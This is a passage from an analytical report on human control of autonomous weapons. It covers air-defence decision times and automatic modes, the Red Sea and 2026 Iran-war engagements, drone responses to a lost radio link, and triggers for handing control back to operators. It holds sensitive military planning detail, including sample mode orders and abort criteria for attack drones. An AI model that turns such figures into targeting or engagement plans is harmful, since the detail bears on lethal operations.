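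The formula gives the most time a crew could have, since it assumes that the only shot comes at the last possible moment. A 300 m/s missile 2 km away arrives in under seven seconds, so if the interceptor misses, there is no time for another. *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* (Altman, 2024) cites CNN's report that, before January 2024, American destroyers in the Red Sea had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. If the ship in the example intercepted at that distance, about 13 km, its interceptor would also have further to fly. The decision time against the slower missile would fall from 72 seconds to 17, enough for two decisions instead of nine.

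### Saturation

In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defender can handle one by one. If ten missiles appear together, one operator has time to approve shots at nine of them if they are all the slower type, but at only one if they are all the faster type.

The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If one arrives every five seconds and the operator spends eight seconds on each, the operator falls three seconds further behind with every missile. The first missile to get through is the 23rd for the slower type and the fourth for the faster type. At one missile every ten seconds, the operator could keep up for as long as the ammunition lasted.

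A Ukrainian unit using NASAMS, a Norwegian-designed air-defence missile system, shot down 12 cruise missiles in two minutes, according to Kyiv Post. A human operator could keep up with that average pace of one every ten seconds, but the article doesn't give the unit's operating mode or the spacing of the missiles.

Equipment can also be saturated, and automatic mode does not solve this problem. Many ship-launched missiles need a radar beam from the ship to light up the target in the last part of the flight. American Ticonderoga-class cruisers have four of these radars and Arleigh Burke destroyers have three, according to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. Newer missiles with their own radar seekers reduce the problem.

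Ammunition can run out even sooner. One Patriot launcher holds up to 12 of the newest interceptors and a battery has six to eight launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, so a full battery has at most 96. That is enough for 48 targets at two interceptors each, or 12 targets at eight each. An article in War on the Rocks describes how large attacks exploit this limit by wearing out sensors and crews, using up interceptors, and drawing expensive shots at cheap targets until some weapons get through. Automatic mode relieves the crew, but it can empty the launchers faster if the software fires at every decoy.

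### Fewer decisions for the same attack

A crew can sometimes avoid the switch by approving missiles in groups. Suppose 12 of the slower missiles arrive in three tight formations. Approving them one at a time would take 96 seconds, and the crew has 72. If an operator can check and select a whole formation in 12 seconds, all three take 36 seconds. The system remains in semi-autonomous mode because an operator has selected each specific group. This risks hitting anything else flying with the group. Kyiv Post reports that three American F-15E fighters were chasing drones over Kuwait when friendly fire brought them down on March 1, 2026.

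Pre-authorising a class of track saves more time but gives up more control. A commander might allow the system to fire at anything on a ballistic path towards the base. The operator then doesn't have to approve each engagement, but the system is in operator-supervised autonomous mode for that class. In a mixed attack of six ballistic missiles and five slower tracks that might be aircraft, approving everything by hand would take one operator 88 seconds. Pre-authorising the ballistic missiles cuts this to 40 seconds, which the operator can spend on the tracks that are hard to identify.

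Some incoming weapons don't need to be intercepted. Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) explains that Patriot's computer predicts where an object is heading and whether it threatens a protected area. David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, said in The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that American crews let a missile land if it will hit empty desert. This saves interceptors and time, but it works less well against missiles that change course late.

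### How four defences divide the work

According to CSIS, one officer in a Patriot crew approves the target and checks it against the rules of engagement, and an assistant gives the launch command. Automatic mode removes that step. Hawley criticises the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence how the software engages targets.

Operators can automate Aegis to varying degrees through doctrine statements that they store in advance. A director at Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, told The War Zone in 2021 that it could in theory run fully autonomously, and that the crew decided how far to trust it. Aegis pairs weapons with targets and can show the operator the reasons or probabilities behind its choices. The crew can then use "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless someone objects.

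He also said there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". That may be true of the fastest missiles, but not of all combat at sea. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes watch teams of 10 to 20 sailors who flag incoming missiles and approve firing orders.

Phalanx is a gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. It has its own search and tracking radars and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, lists an automatic and a manual mode for air defence. Because the gun engages missiles that are only a few seconds away, the useful decision for the crew is whether to have it switched on and in automatic mode beforehand.

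Ukrainian defences against drones rely much more on people. In *How Ukraine's air defence warriors take aim at Putin's drone swarms*, Tucker (2025) describes visiting a battery where six soldiers sat at eleven screens in the control cabin, watching tracks and discussing what the aircraft might do next. Propeller-driven attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed are slow enough to give crews time for this.

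| System | What the machine does | What people do with automatic fire off | What people do with it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Tracks, identifies, ranks and calculates the intercept | Approve and order each launch | Watch, and stop a shot they think is wrong |
| Aegis | Tracks, and pairs weapons with targets | Approve firing orders | Write the rules beforehand, then object if needed |
| Phalanx | Searches, tracks and aims by itself | Decide when to fire | Decide when to switch it on, then watch |
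| Ukrainian anti-drone battery | Displays tracks from several sources | Identify targets and decide to fire | Tucker describes no such setting |

### Ballistic missiles, aircraft and partial switches

According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system used only against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There was little else at that altitude to mistake for a warhead, and a mistaken shot was a tolerable risk in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly, so the Army told crews in its first guidance for the system not to use automatic mode.

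In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley, who is otherwise a critic of the mode, accepts its use against ballistic missiles because he considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each one. He also thinks an operator who interferes too much in a saturation attack can do as much harm as one who trusts the machine blindly.

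Ballistic missiles are also easier to identify than aircraft because of their distinctive path. One officer told Ziezulewicz that he knew what a missile was from its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". Another said that the labels for an enemy drone and a friendly jet on the same bearing can switch on the screen. With 15 aircraft in the air as well as missiles and drones, he said, sorting them out is "very, very hard".

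Those differences are a good reason to switch only part of the system. The Patriot of 1987 had one engagement switch for all targets, but by 2003 batteries could be in a mode Hawley calls "tactical ballistic missile automatic". An Aegis crew can do the same with a doctrine statement. Hold volumes can also limit automatic fire by direction, for example to the seaward side if airliners approach from the land.

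A limit by type works only as well as the radar's classification. Ships in the Red Sea regularly saw false tracks that seemed to approach them at 780 knots and then vanished, according to a former destroyer captain whom Ziezulewicz interviewed. That is about 400 metres a second, fast enough to meet the speed condition in the invented Aegis rule from the planning example. The captain worried that crews would get used to dismissing such tracks and one day dismiss a real missile. A system following an automatic rule could instead fire at clutter.

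### What is public about the Red Sea

The US Navy has published a good deal about what its ships shot down in the Red Sea from October 2023, but very little about how they did it. The Carney alone had 51 engagements, and it faced 19 threats on October 19, 2023. Its captain declined to discuss which weapons the ship used. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) reported that Navy officials gave details of almost none of the destroyers' engagements. The accounts above therefore don't show how often Aegis fired under an automatic rule and how often an officer approved the shot.

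The strongest candidate for a case of automatic fire is the destroyer USS Gravely's defence against a Houthi cruise missile on January 30, 2024. The missile came within about a mile before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds, less than the eight seconds that the example allows for one decision. The gun was probably in automatic mode, but the crew may have been tracking the missile for much longer and could have authorised fire in advance. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reports that a defence official confirmed the use of Phalanx but wouldn't explain why the ship's longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile.

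The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly F/A-18 jets in December 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy's investigation treats this as a human decision and found the captain's choice to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The ship's team mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and the data network that shares tracks had both been failing, and observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

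Keeping a person in charge of each shot did not protect the jets, because the people had the same bad data as the computer and also held a false belief. The equipment was also partly at fault, since the Navy afterwards spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

### What is public about the 2026 war with Iran

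The war that began on February 28, 2026 put far more pressure on air defences. By mid-March, Iran had launched more than 1,475 drones and 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf, according to Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026). The National (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates detected 205 ballistic missiles in one week and destroyed 190. These totals don't show whether crews were saturated, because a few large salvos might overwhelm crews who could manage the same number of missiles spread evenly over a week.

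The main public claim about modes comes from a March 2026 article in The Times of London, based partly on interviews with Ukrainian officers. According to Kyiv Post's summary, Gulf crews "often" left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover, whereas Ukrainian operators stayed at their posts and controlled fire by hand. UNITED24 Media's *Eight Missile for One Drone*, which summarises the same article, uses "sometimes" instead of "often". Neither summary names the systems or the units.

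Evidence on Gulf firing habits is limited. Robert Hamilton, a retired Army colonel, said in PBS's *Retired Army colonel explains why Patriot missiles are so valuable* that the only good evidence was what Ukrainian specialists had reported after helping there. Those specialists have first-hand knowledge, but their government has an interest in showing that its methods are better.

If the claim is true, it affects human control as well as ammunition. An operator who has gone to a shelter without a console can't stop a wrong shot, so in practice the system is fully autonomous. Crews have a good reason to take cover, since an enemy will aim at the radar and the control truck. A protected room with a working console would let them take cover and still do their job.

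American practice may have differed. Shank described a human decision-maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. He was explaining in general terms how an investigation of a failed interception would work, so his account doesn't show how any particular battery was set.

The loss of the three F-15Es is poor evidence about automatic mode, although Kyiv Post mentions it just before the claim about crews taking cover. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), which covers Iranian pilots who say their raid caused the confusion, attributes it to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If a pilot fired, the settings of Kuwait's ground-based missiles were irrelevant to the loss.

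### Whether speed makes automatic mode necessary

Speed makes automatic mode necessary in two situations. In the first, an operator has too little time to make even one decision, and adding operators doesn't help because it doesn't make any of them faster. In the second, there are more targets than the whole crew can decide on in the time available, even after the crew groups them and ignores those that will miss.

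Having no automatic defence ready is dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing thirty-seven sailors. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) recounts that the crew had not activated the ship's Phalanx gun and that the Stark never fired a shot. But the ship's fire-control radar was also on standby, and the officer in charge of its weapons had not tracked the aircraft properly, so the crew might also have protected the ship by using the time before the launch better.

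Outside those two situations, a commander can often buy time. The table shows what different changes would do for the ship facing 900 m/s missiles:

| Change | Decision time | Decisions before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 1 |
| A second operator | 15 s | 2 |
| Five seconds per decision instead of eight | 15 s | 3 |
| 30% more detection range | 24 s | 3 |
| An aircraft or forward radar that detects missiles at 100 km | 96 s | 11 |

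A second operator helps only if the two operators divide the targets between them. A clearer display can shorten each decision with little added risk, but skipping checks to save time is dangerous.

A 30% increase in range gives 61% more decision time, because the system time stays the same. CSIS reports a range increase of that size from one upgrade of Patriot's radar. A more powerful radar wouldn't help the ship, however, because the horizon hides the missile. To get the same increase, the ship would have to raise its antenna from 20 metres to about 42, or get its warning from a sensor somewhere else.

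Kuwait is taking the second route. Binnie (2026) reported in *US approves IBCS for Kuwait* that in May 2026 the United States approved the emergency sale of a command network that links air-defence systems. But an enemy can take away warning by attacking the sensors that provide it, and Iran had reportedly hit 12 American and allied radars and satellite terminals by late March. Shank noted that one Patriot battery's radar can sometimes serve another battery that has lost its own, if they are close enough. A mode order that relies on distant sensors should specify what the crew does if those sensors stop working, since a crew that planned for 96 seconds could suddenly have 15.

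Ukraine's experience is the best evidence against the claim as a general rule. Its Patriot crews often turn off automatic targeting and wait until the last moment to engage newer Russian ballistic missiles, which fly complicated paths. They also use manual mode to avoid wasting interceptors on cheap drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting. They have learned to fire one interceptor at a ballistic missile, where the standard is two or more.

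This doesn't refute Hawley, because "manual" in these reports may only mean that a person approves a launch that the computer has worked out. Ukraine's crews are also unusually experienced. Their results don't show whether Hawley is right either. Santora reported that they shot down all 34 ballistic missiles fired at Kyiv in May and June 2023, but his article doesn't give the mode they used. By July 2026 they had stopped only 164 of the 521 fired at Ukraine that year, but the shortage of interceptors is enough to explain that. On one night that month, Ukraine downed 326 of 351 drones and none of the ballistic missiles, according to The War Zone's *Out Of Patriot Interceptors, Ukraine Can’t Down Any Ballistic Missiles Striking Kyiv*.

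Like Ukraine, the United States is short of interceptors. American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in the first five weeks of the war with Iran, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). By September, a new Iranian method of attack was using up American interceptors even faster, according to n-tv's *Irans neue Angriffsmethode "frisst" US-Abwehrraketen auf* (2026). When each interceptor costs millions of dollars and few are left, it is worth accepting several seconds of delay so that a person can decline a bad shot.

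Slow drones usually allow that delay. If the radar detects a drone only 8 km away, flying at 50 metres a second, the crew in the example still has 107 seconds, enough for 13 decisions. A hundred such drones would be too many for the crew, and it would then make more sense to set cheap guns to automatic than Patriot.

Automatic mode also gives its supervisors no extra time. If ten fast missiles arrive together and the crew has 15 seconds, an operator who takes eight seconds to judge a track can properly check only one before launch in either mode. The system fires at the other nine only in automatic mode. Protection for a friendly aircraft among the unchecked tracks then has to come mainly from the limits on type, height and direction that the commander set earlier.

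Switching also takes time, because someone has to recognise the attack, get permission and change the setting. If that takes ten seconds, only five of the 15 seconds remain. A crew that expects fast missiles therefore has to either switch when it gets warning of a launch, before its own radar has detected anything, or have a chief with standing permission to switch alone.

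## What the weapon does when the radio link fails

A remotely controlled drone can change operating mode without anyone deciding at the time that it should. If jamming, a hill or a damaged antenna cuts the radio link, the operator can no longer steer the drone or order it to strike. The drone then carries out whatever response its makers or crew programmed beforehand, and that response becomes its operating mode.

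Most uncrewed systems crash or drift off course when they lose their radio link, according to CSIS. If a drone can do better than that, someone has to choose its response before takeoff, because nobody can send it instructions once the link fails.

### Five responses to a lost link

The table runs from the least autonomous response to the most autonomous one.

| Response | What the drone does | Who selects the target | Mode after the loss |
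|---|---|---|---|
| Return or land | Flies to a stored point, or comes down where it is | Nobody, as it attacks nothing | No attack |
| Loiter and wait | Circles or hovers until the link returns or a timer runs out | An operator, if the link returns | No attack while it waits |
| Abort | Breaks off an attack and disarms itself or crashes somewhere safe | Nobody, as the attack ends | No attack |
| Continue | Homes in on a target selected before the loss | An operator, before the loss | Semi-autonomous |
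| Search | Looks for something that matches a stored description | The machine | Fully autonomous |

Under the American definitions, a drone that returns, loiters, aborts or continues when its radio link fails stays semi-autonomous, because any target it attacks was selected by an operator. It becomes fully autonomous if it searches for a new target. An operator-supervised drone also becomes fully autonomous if it keeps selecting targets after the link fails, because its operator can no longer stop it.

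The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 version has no such clause. A drone built to search for targets after losing its link still can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but the old clause made the prohibition explicit for designers. The overdue update to the directive could restore it.

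The current Department of Defense directive still requires a drone without a link to stop an attack if it can't finish within the set limits on time and area, because it can't ask an operator for more input. However, the directive doesn't require a drone to abort every time it loses its link, and it specifies that minimising failures does not mean never attacking.

The cautious responses also have problems. An attack drone that flies home with a live warhead endangers its crew, and an enemy who follows it may find them. Loitering only postpones the choice, unless the link comes back in time for the operator to take over again. A drone that has ten minutes of battery left and needs six to get home can wait for four at most.

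### Choosing a response before takeoff

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small attack drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. Its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 20 seconds. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second moves 200 metres in that time. If the vehicle is driving straight away from the drone, the gap closes at 15 metres a second, so the drone needs 33 seconds to catch it and the vehicle covers 333 metres.

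If the link fails at the start of this approach, the drone can continue as a semi-autonomous weapon only when the operator has already selected the vehicle. If the operator was still searching the road, the drone itself will select any target it attacks.

While the vehicle is in the camera's view, the drone follows it, so the vehicle's movement matters little. If the drone lost sight of the vehicle and flew to its last known position, it could miss by 200 metres.

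Short gaps are harder to judge. If the target vehicle disappears behind trees for three seconds, it could reappear 30 metres away. A similar vehicle could also have moved 30 metres in that time, so the drone could confuse the two if they were within 60 metres of each other when the target disappeared. For a gap of 20 seconds, that distance grows to 400 metres.

The operator's selection can also go out of date while the drone keeps the target in sight, because the surroundings change. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres in 20 seconds, which may be far enough to reach the blast area around a vehicle that was alone when the operator selected it. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer abort the attack, and it will go ahead unless the drone's software can recognise people and is programmed to stop for them.

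Aborting is safe only if the drone has somewhere safe to come down. In July 2026, a Russian drone that its operators had sent towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three people when it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone that aborts by diving into a street could also kill people nearby. A crew can reduce this danger by routing the drone's approach over open ground, or by using a drone that can disarm its warhead in flight.

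A mode order for the drone in the example could turn these criteria into instructions:

| Situation after the link fails | Response |
|---|---|
| The operator has selected no target | Loiter for two minutes, then return to a recovery point |
| The target stays in view | Continue |
| The target is out of view for up to three seconds, with no similar vehicle within 60 metres | Continue if the camera finds it again |
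| The target is out of view for longer, or a similar vehicle is within 60 metres when it disappears | Abort over open ground |
| More than 40 seconds have passed since the selection, or the drone has left the mission area | Abort over open ground |

The 40-second limit leaves a small margin for the 33-second chase. A slower drone or a faster target would need different figures.

The order also assumes that the drone can recognise a similar vehicle. If it can't, the operator has to apply that rule before the link fails, by selecting only vehicles with nothing similar nearby. The operator also needs to know at all times how the drone will respond if the link fails. The Department of Defense requires controls that clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and for a drone near a jammer, the controls should also show its response to a lost link.

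### Fibre-optic control and onboard guidance

Shekhovtsov writes in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* that jamming has been the main force behind drone development on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. An unguided drone most needs steering in those seconds.

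One solution is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it as it flies. The cable carries the operator's commands and the camera picture. Radio jamming can't disrupt this link, so the drone stays remotely controlled until impact, and the operator can still turn it away in the last second.

The fibre-optic cable adds weight, which reduces the drone's payload and endurance, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Fibre-optic drones reportedly miss their target up to 80% of the time, according to Army Technology, which doesn't say who measured this or how many misses each cause accounts for. The figure is a poor basis for choosing between fibre-optic and radio drones without a matching figure for radio drones flown against the same targets.

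The other solution is to put the final guidance on board the drone. NPR watched a Fourth Law crew test the TFL-1 outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone towards a car that an employee was driving and selected the car on the screen. A red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its computer had learned to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage.

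The demonstration shows that the drone can follow a moving car, but the company chose the place and the target, and NPR doesn't mention any jamming. A Ukrainian drone pilot called Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked badly on moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. He expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. He may have tried an earlier or different product.

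Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, has a simpler form of guidance. According to CSIS, the operator locks on to a target and the drone's software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, even if the link fails. The software doesn't identify the object. If the target drives behind a building and a bus comes out on the other side, a tracker of this kind may follow the bus without registering an error.

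It is also easy to mistake manual steering for software guidance. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone has reported that it hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to suggest that software controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering. A Lancet operator has separately described switching on an AI feature for the final approach, so operators probably use both methods.

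### How many there are and how often they hit

The best-known accuracy figures are estimates. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. The article said Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, up from 0.5%. That would have meant about a million drones. Her report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes software that makers can add to many kinds of drone, which would make such a rapid increase more plausible.

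Breaking Defense calculated that the change would easily increase killing power twelve-fold. Better guidance accounts for only part of that. If Ukraine bought the same number of drones and half of them became three to four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise to between 2 and 2.5 times the old level. A twelve-fold increase would also require about five or six times as many drones.

The comparison of hit rates may not be fair either. Units might give guided drones to their best pilots, which would make the guidance look better than it is, or save them for targets that other drones can't reach because of jamming, which would make it look worse.

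Figures for 2026 mostly count drones without separating those with onboard guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says in an interview for *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) that Ukraine will produce more than seven million first-person-view drones in 2026. A pilot flies these small drones through an onboard camera. Azhnyuk, whose company sells onboard guidance, doesn't give the share that have it. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the TFL-1 drone. Mother Jones describes AI control over the last 500 metres as a feature of many drones in the war, but also gives no number.

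Onboard guidance has spread to longer-range weapons. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, it became widespread on small drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. One of these is the American-made Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The article doesn't say how many of the drones hit a target.

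Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets in September 2025. CSIS found that all the Molniya versions then in mass production had basic AI functions. The launch figures, like those for the Hornet, don't show how many drones hit their targets.

### Four disputed weapons and operations

Most public claims about what a drone did without its radio link come from its maker, from an army or intelligence service at war, or from analysts who weren't there. The evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others.

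In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones in June 2025. The account of how the drones were guided comes from Ukraine, which claims, according to El HuffPost, that AI took some of them to their targets after they had lost contact with their operators. El HuffPost doesn't give the number. If operators had already selected the target groups on their screens, as Just Security describes, those drones were semi-autonomous, even if their software chose between aircraft within a group. Parked bombers can't scatter as a tank formation can, so the drones would have found the group much as the operators had last seen it.

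**Switchblade 600.** Earlier versions could pursue a selected target without a data link, which is the "continue" response. According to Just Security, a person largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. The account describes the design but no particular strike in which a Switchblade lost its link and hit its target, so it doesn't show how well the weapon worked.

The 2021 UN report on Libya described Kargu-2 attacks without a data connection between operator and drone. This fits two of the responses in the table. An operator could have selected a convoy before the drone continued alone, which would make the attack semi-autonomous, or the drone could have searched for a target itself, which would make it fully autonomous. Analysts who concluded that the drone was autonomous need evidence that nobody had selected the target first, and the missing connection isn't enough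 to show that. The manufacturer replied that a person is meant to carry out the strikes, but a unit in Libya may not have used the drone as the company intended.

The evidence for autonomy is much better for the V2U, a Russian drone, because Ukrainian specialists have taken captured ones apart. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software.

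A drone without a modem can't receive a target after launch. It could still be flying to stored coordinates, as a cruise missile can, but its computer and the recognition software it reportedly runs make it more likely that the drone selects its own target. CSIS writes in one place that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and elsewhere treats this as settled. "Likely" fits the evidence better, particularly because much of it comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

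The evidence that V2Us work together is weaker. CSIS suggests that they recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose their targets as a group, but V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

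The wreckage of a Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, with a Jetson Orin on board, adds to the evidence on Russian autonomy. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, investigators found terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to attack, which they could read because Russia hadn't encrypted them. Ukrainian officials also reported that none of the half-dozen drones in the group gave off radio signals. The code shows what the drone could look for. The investigators reasonably concluded that it had picked out the propane tanks on this flight, but the code doesn't confirm this, and the drone crashed before it could hit them.

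### Whether jamming leads to machine selection

People who make onboard guidance say it carries out a decision that a person has already made. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target. Azhnyuk compared the company's drones to calculators and said a robot uprising was no more likely with them than with a warehouse of artillery shells.

If a drone locks on to its target before the link fails, there is a good argument for letting it continue the attack. Operators can't recall an artillery shell either, and a shell can't follow a truck that has moved. Onboard guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the target the operator chose. Without it, a jammed drone may come down in an unintended place with a live warhead.

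The argument depends on where the link fails. If jamming starts 500 metres from the target, the operator can usually see the vehicle and select it in time. If it starts five kilometres away, the drone needs 200 seconds to reach the target, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second can travel two kilometres in that time. The operator may not even be able to see a vehicle to select at that distance. If so, the commander has to accept losing the drone, find a link that works, or let the drone search for a target itself.

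Russia appears to have chosen to let its drones search for targets on their own. Within a few months, the V2U no longer carried a modem. Tom's Hardware reports that AI-guided test flights of the Molniya began in May 2026, after months of trials in which V2Us chose their own targets. The earlier Molniya needed an operator to lock on to a target first. Jamming is the obvious reason for these changes, since a drone without a radio link has no link for the enemy to jam.

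Ukraine has moved in the same direction, though how far is disputed. Zhluktenko maintains that humans remain significantly involved in every system in use, especially in choosing targets. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that its quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Fedorov was in a better position to know about secret trials, and he had little reason to invent something that could embarrass his own side.

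Accounts of the Hornet show how easily semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons are confused. In El HuffPost's account, an operator selects the target and the drone completes the attack if its Starlink antenna loses the satellites in a steep dive, which makes it semi-autonomous. A Janes analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes hundreds of drones flying towards a rough area and AI directing them onto military targets "as they find them". That would make the drones fully autonomous unless an operator approves each target over the satellite link, which the analyst doesn't mention. Both accounts could be true of different missions.

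In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said drones needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication. The evidence on the V2U and Fedorov's account contradict this for at least some weapons. Letting a drone search alone is still risky, however. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians when it began to search.

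Azhnyuk also told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days. This argument for letting machines decide is more convincing for air defence, where a missile may leave no time for a human decision, than for an attack on a supply road. An operator with a working link needs only seconds to select a truck, which will usually still be within reach. In a road attack, the problem is communication with the weapon, and the machine's speed doesn't make its decisions better.

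Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to let machines select targets, but it doesn't force them to. Fibre-optic cable keeps a person in control at shorter ranges, and satellite links can do so at longer ones. Armies can also afford to abort an attack when the drone is cheap. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, far less than most of the things it might hit by mistake. The missed target is a greater loss than the drone, and a commander who loses most drones to jamming will find that hard to accept.

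To abort when the wrong vehicle comes into view, a drone has to tell vehicles apart. That ability is much of what it needs to search for them, which makes it harder to restrict the drone to aborting. The same camera and computer can support either response, so a buyer who wants only the abort response needs a software lock on the search function and a test with the link cut.

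## Returning control to the operator

A weapon should return to a mode with more human control when the reason for using a more autonomous mode no longer applies, or when the weapon's choices have become less reliable. A crew can take a minute to make the change after a raid ends, but has only seconds if a friendly helicopter flies into the firing area.

The Department of Defense requires a weapon's controls to show its status clearly and to have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The department's AI principles call for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither rule specifies when a crew should disengage or deactivate a system, so the mode order must specify it.

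### Triggers and signals

| Trigger | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The raid ends | No new hostile track for a set time | Return to semi-autonomous mode |
| Friendly aircraft or civilians enter the area | A friendly track, a call from air traffic control, or people on camera | Return at once and stop any shot that could hit them |
| Identification sources disagree | One source marks a track as friendly and another as hostile | Block fire at that track; return if it keeps happening |
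| Sensors degrade | Tracks jump or drop out, or a camera fails | Return, and tighten the rules on what the crew may fire at |
| The weapon nears a limit of area or time | Its own forecast shows that it can't finish within the limit | End the attack or ask an operator |
| A lost link returns | Data flows steadily both ways for a set time | Show the weapon's status, then hand over control |

Official warnings are a poor signal that a raid has ended. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a manual for air-defence forces, defines three warning colours: red when an attack is imminent or under way, yellow when one is probable, and white when one is improbable. The area air defence commander sets the baseline, and subordinate commanders may issue a higher warning for their own region but not a lower one. A base could therefore stay on yellow long after its crew has shot down the last drone, and a crew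 that waited for white would leave its guns in automatic mode unnecessarily.

The Army usually combines two ways of identifying aircraft, and they can disagree. Positive identification relies on an aircraft's appearance or its response to an electronic challenge. Procedural identification relies on where, when and how high it flies. A helicopter with a broken transponder may be in the right lane at the right time and still fail the challenge. An operator can telephone the tower or call the pilot, which is a good reason to give the identification decision to a person.

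When sensors fail, a person may be no better able than the software to identify targets, as when the crew of USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets. A crew that takes back control with degraded sensors should therefore also tighten its weapons control status, unless it has another source of information.

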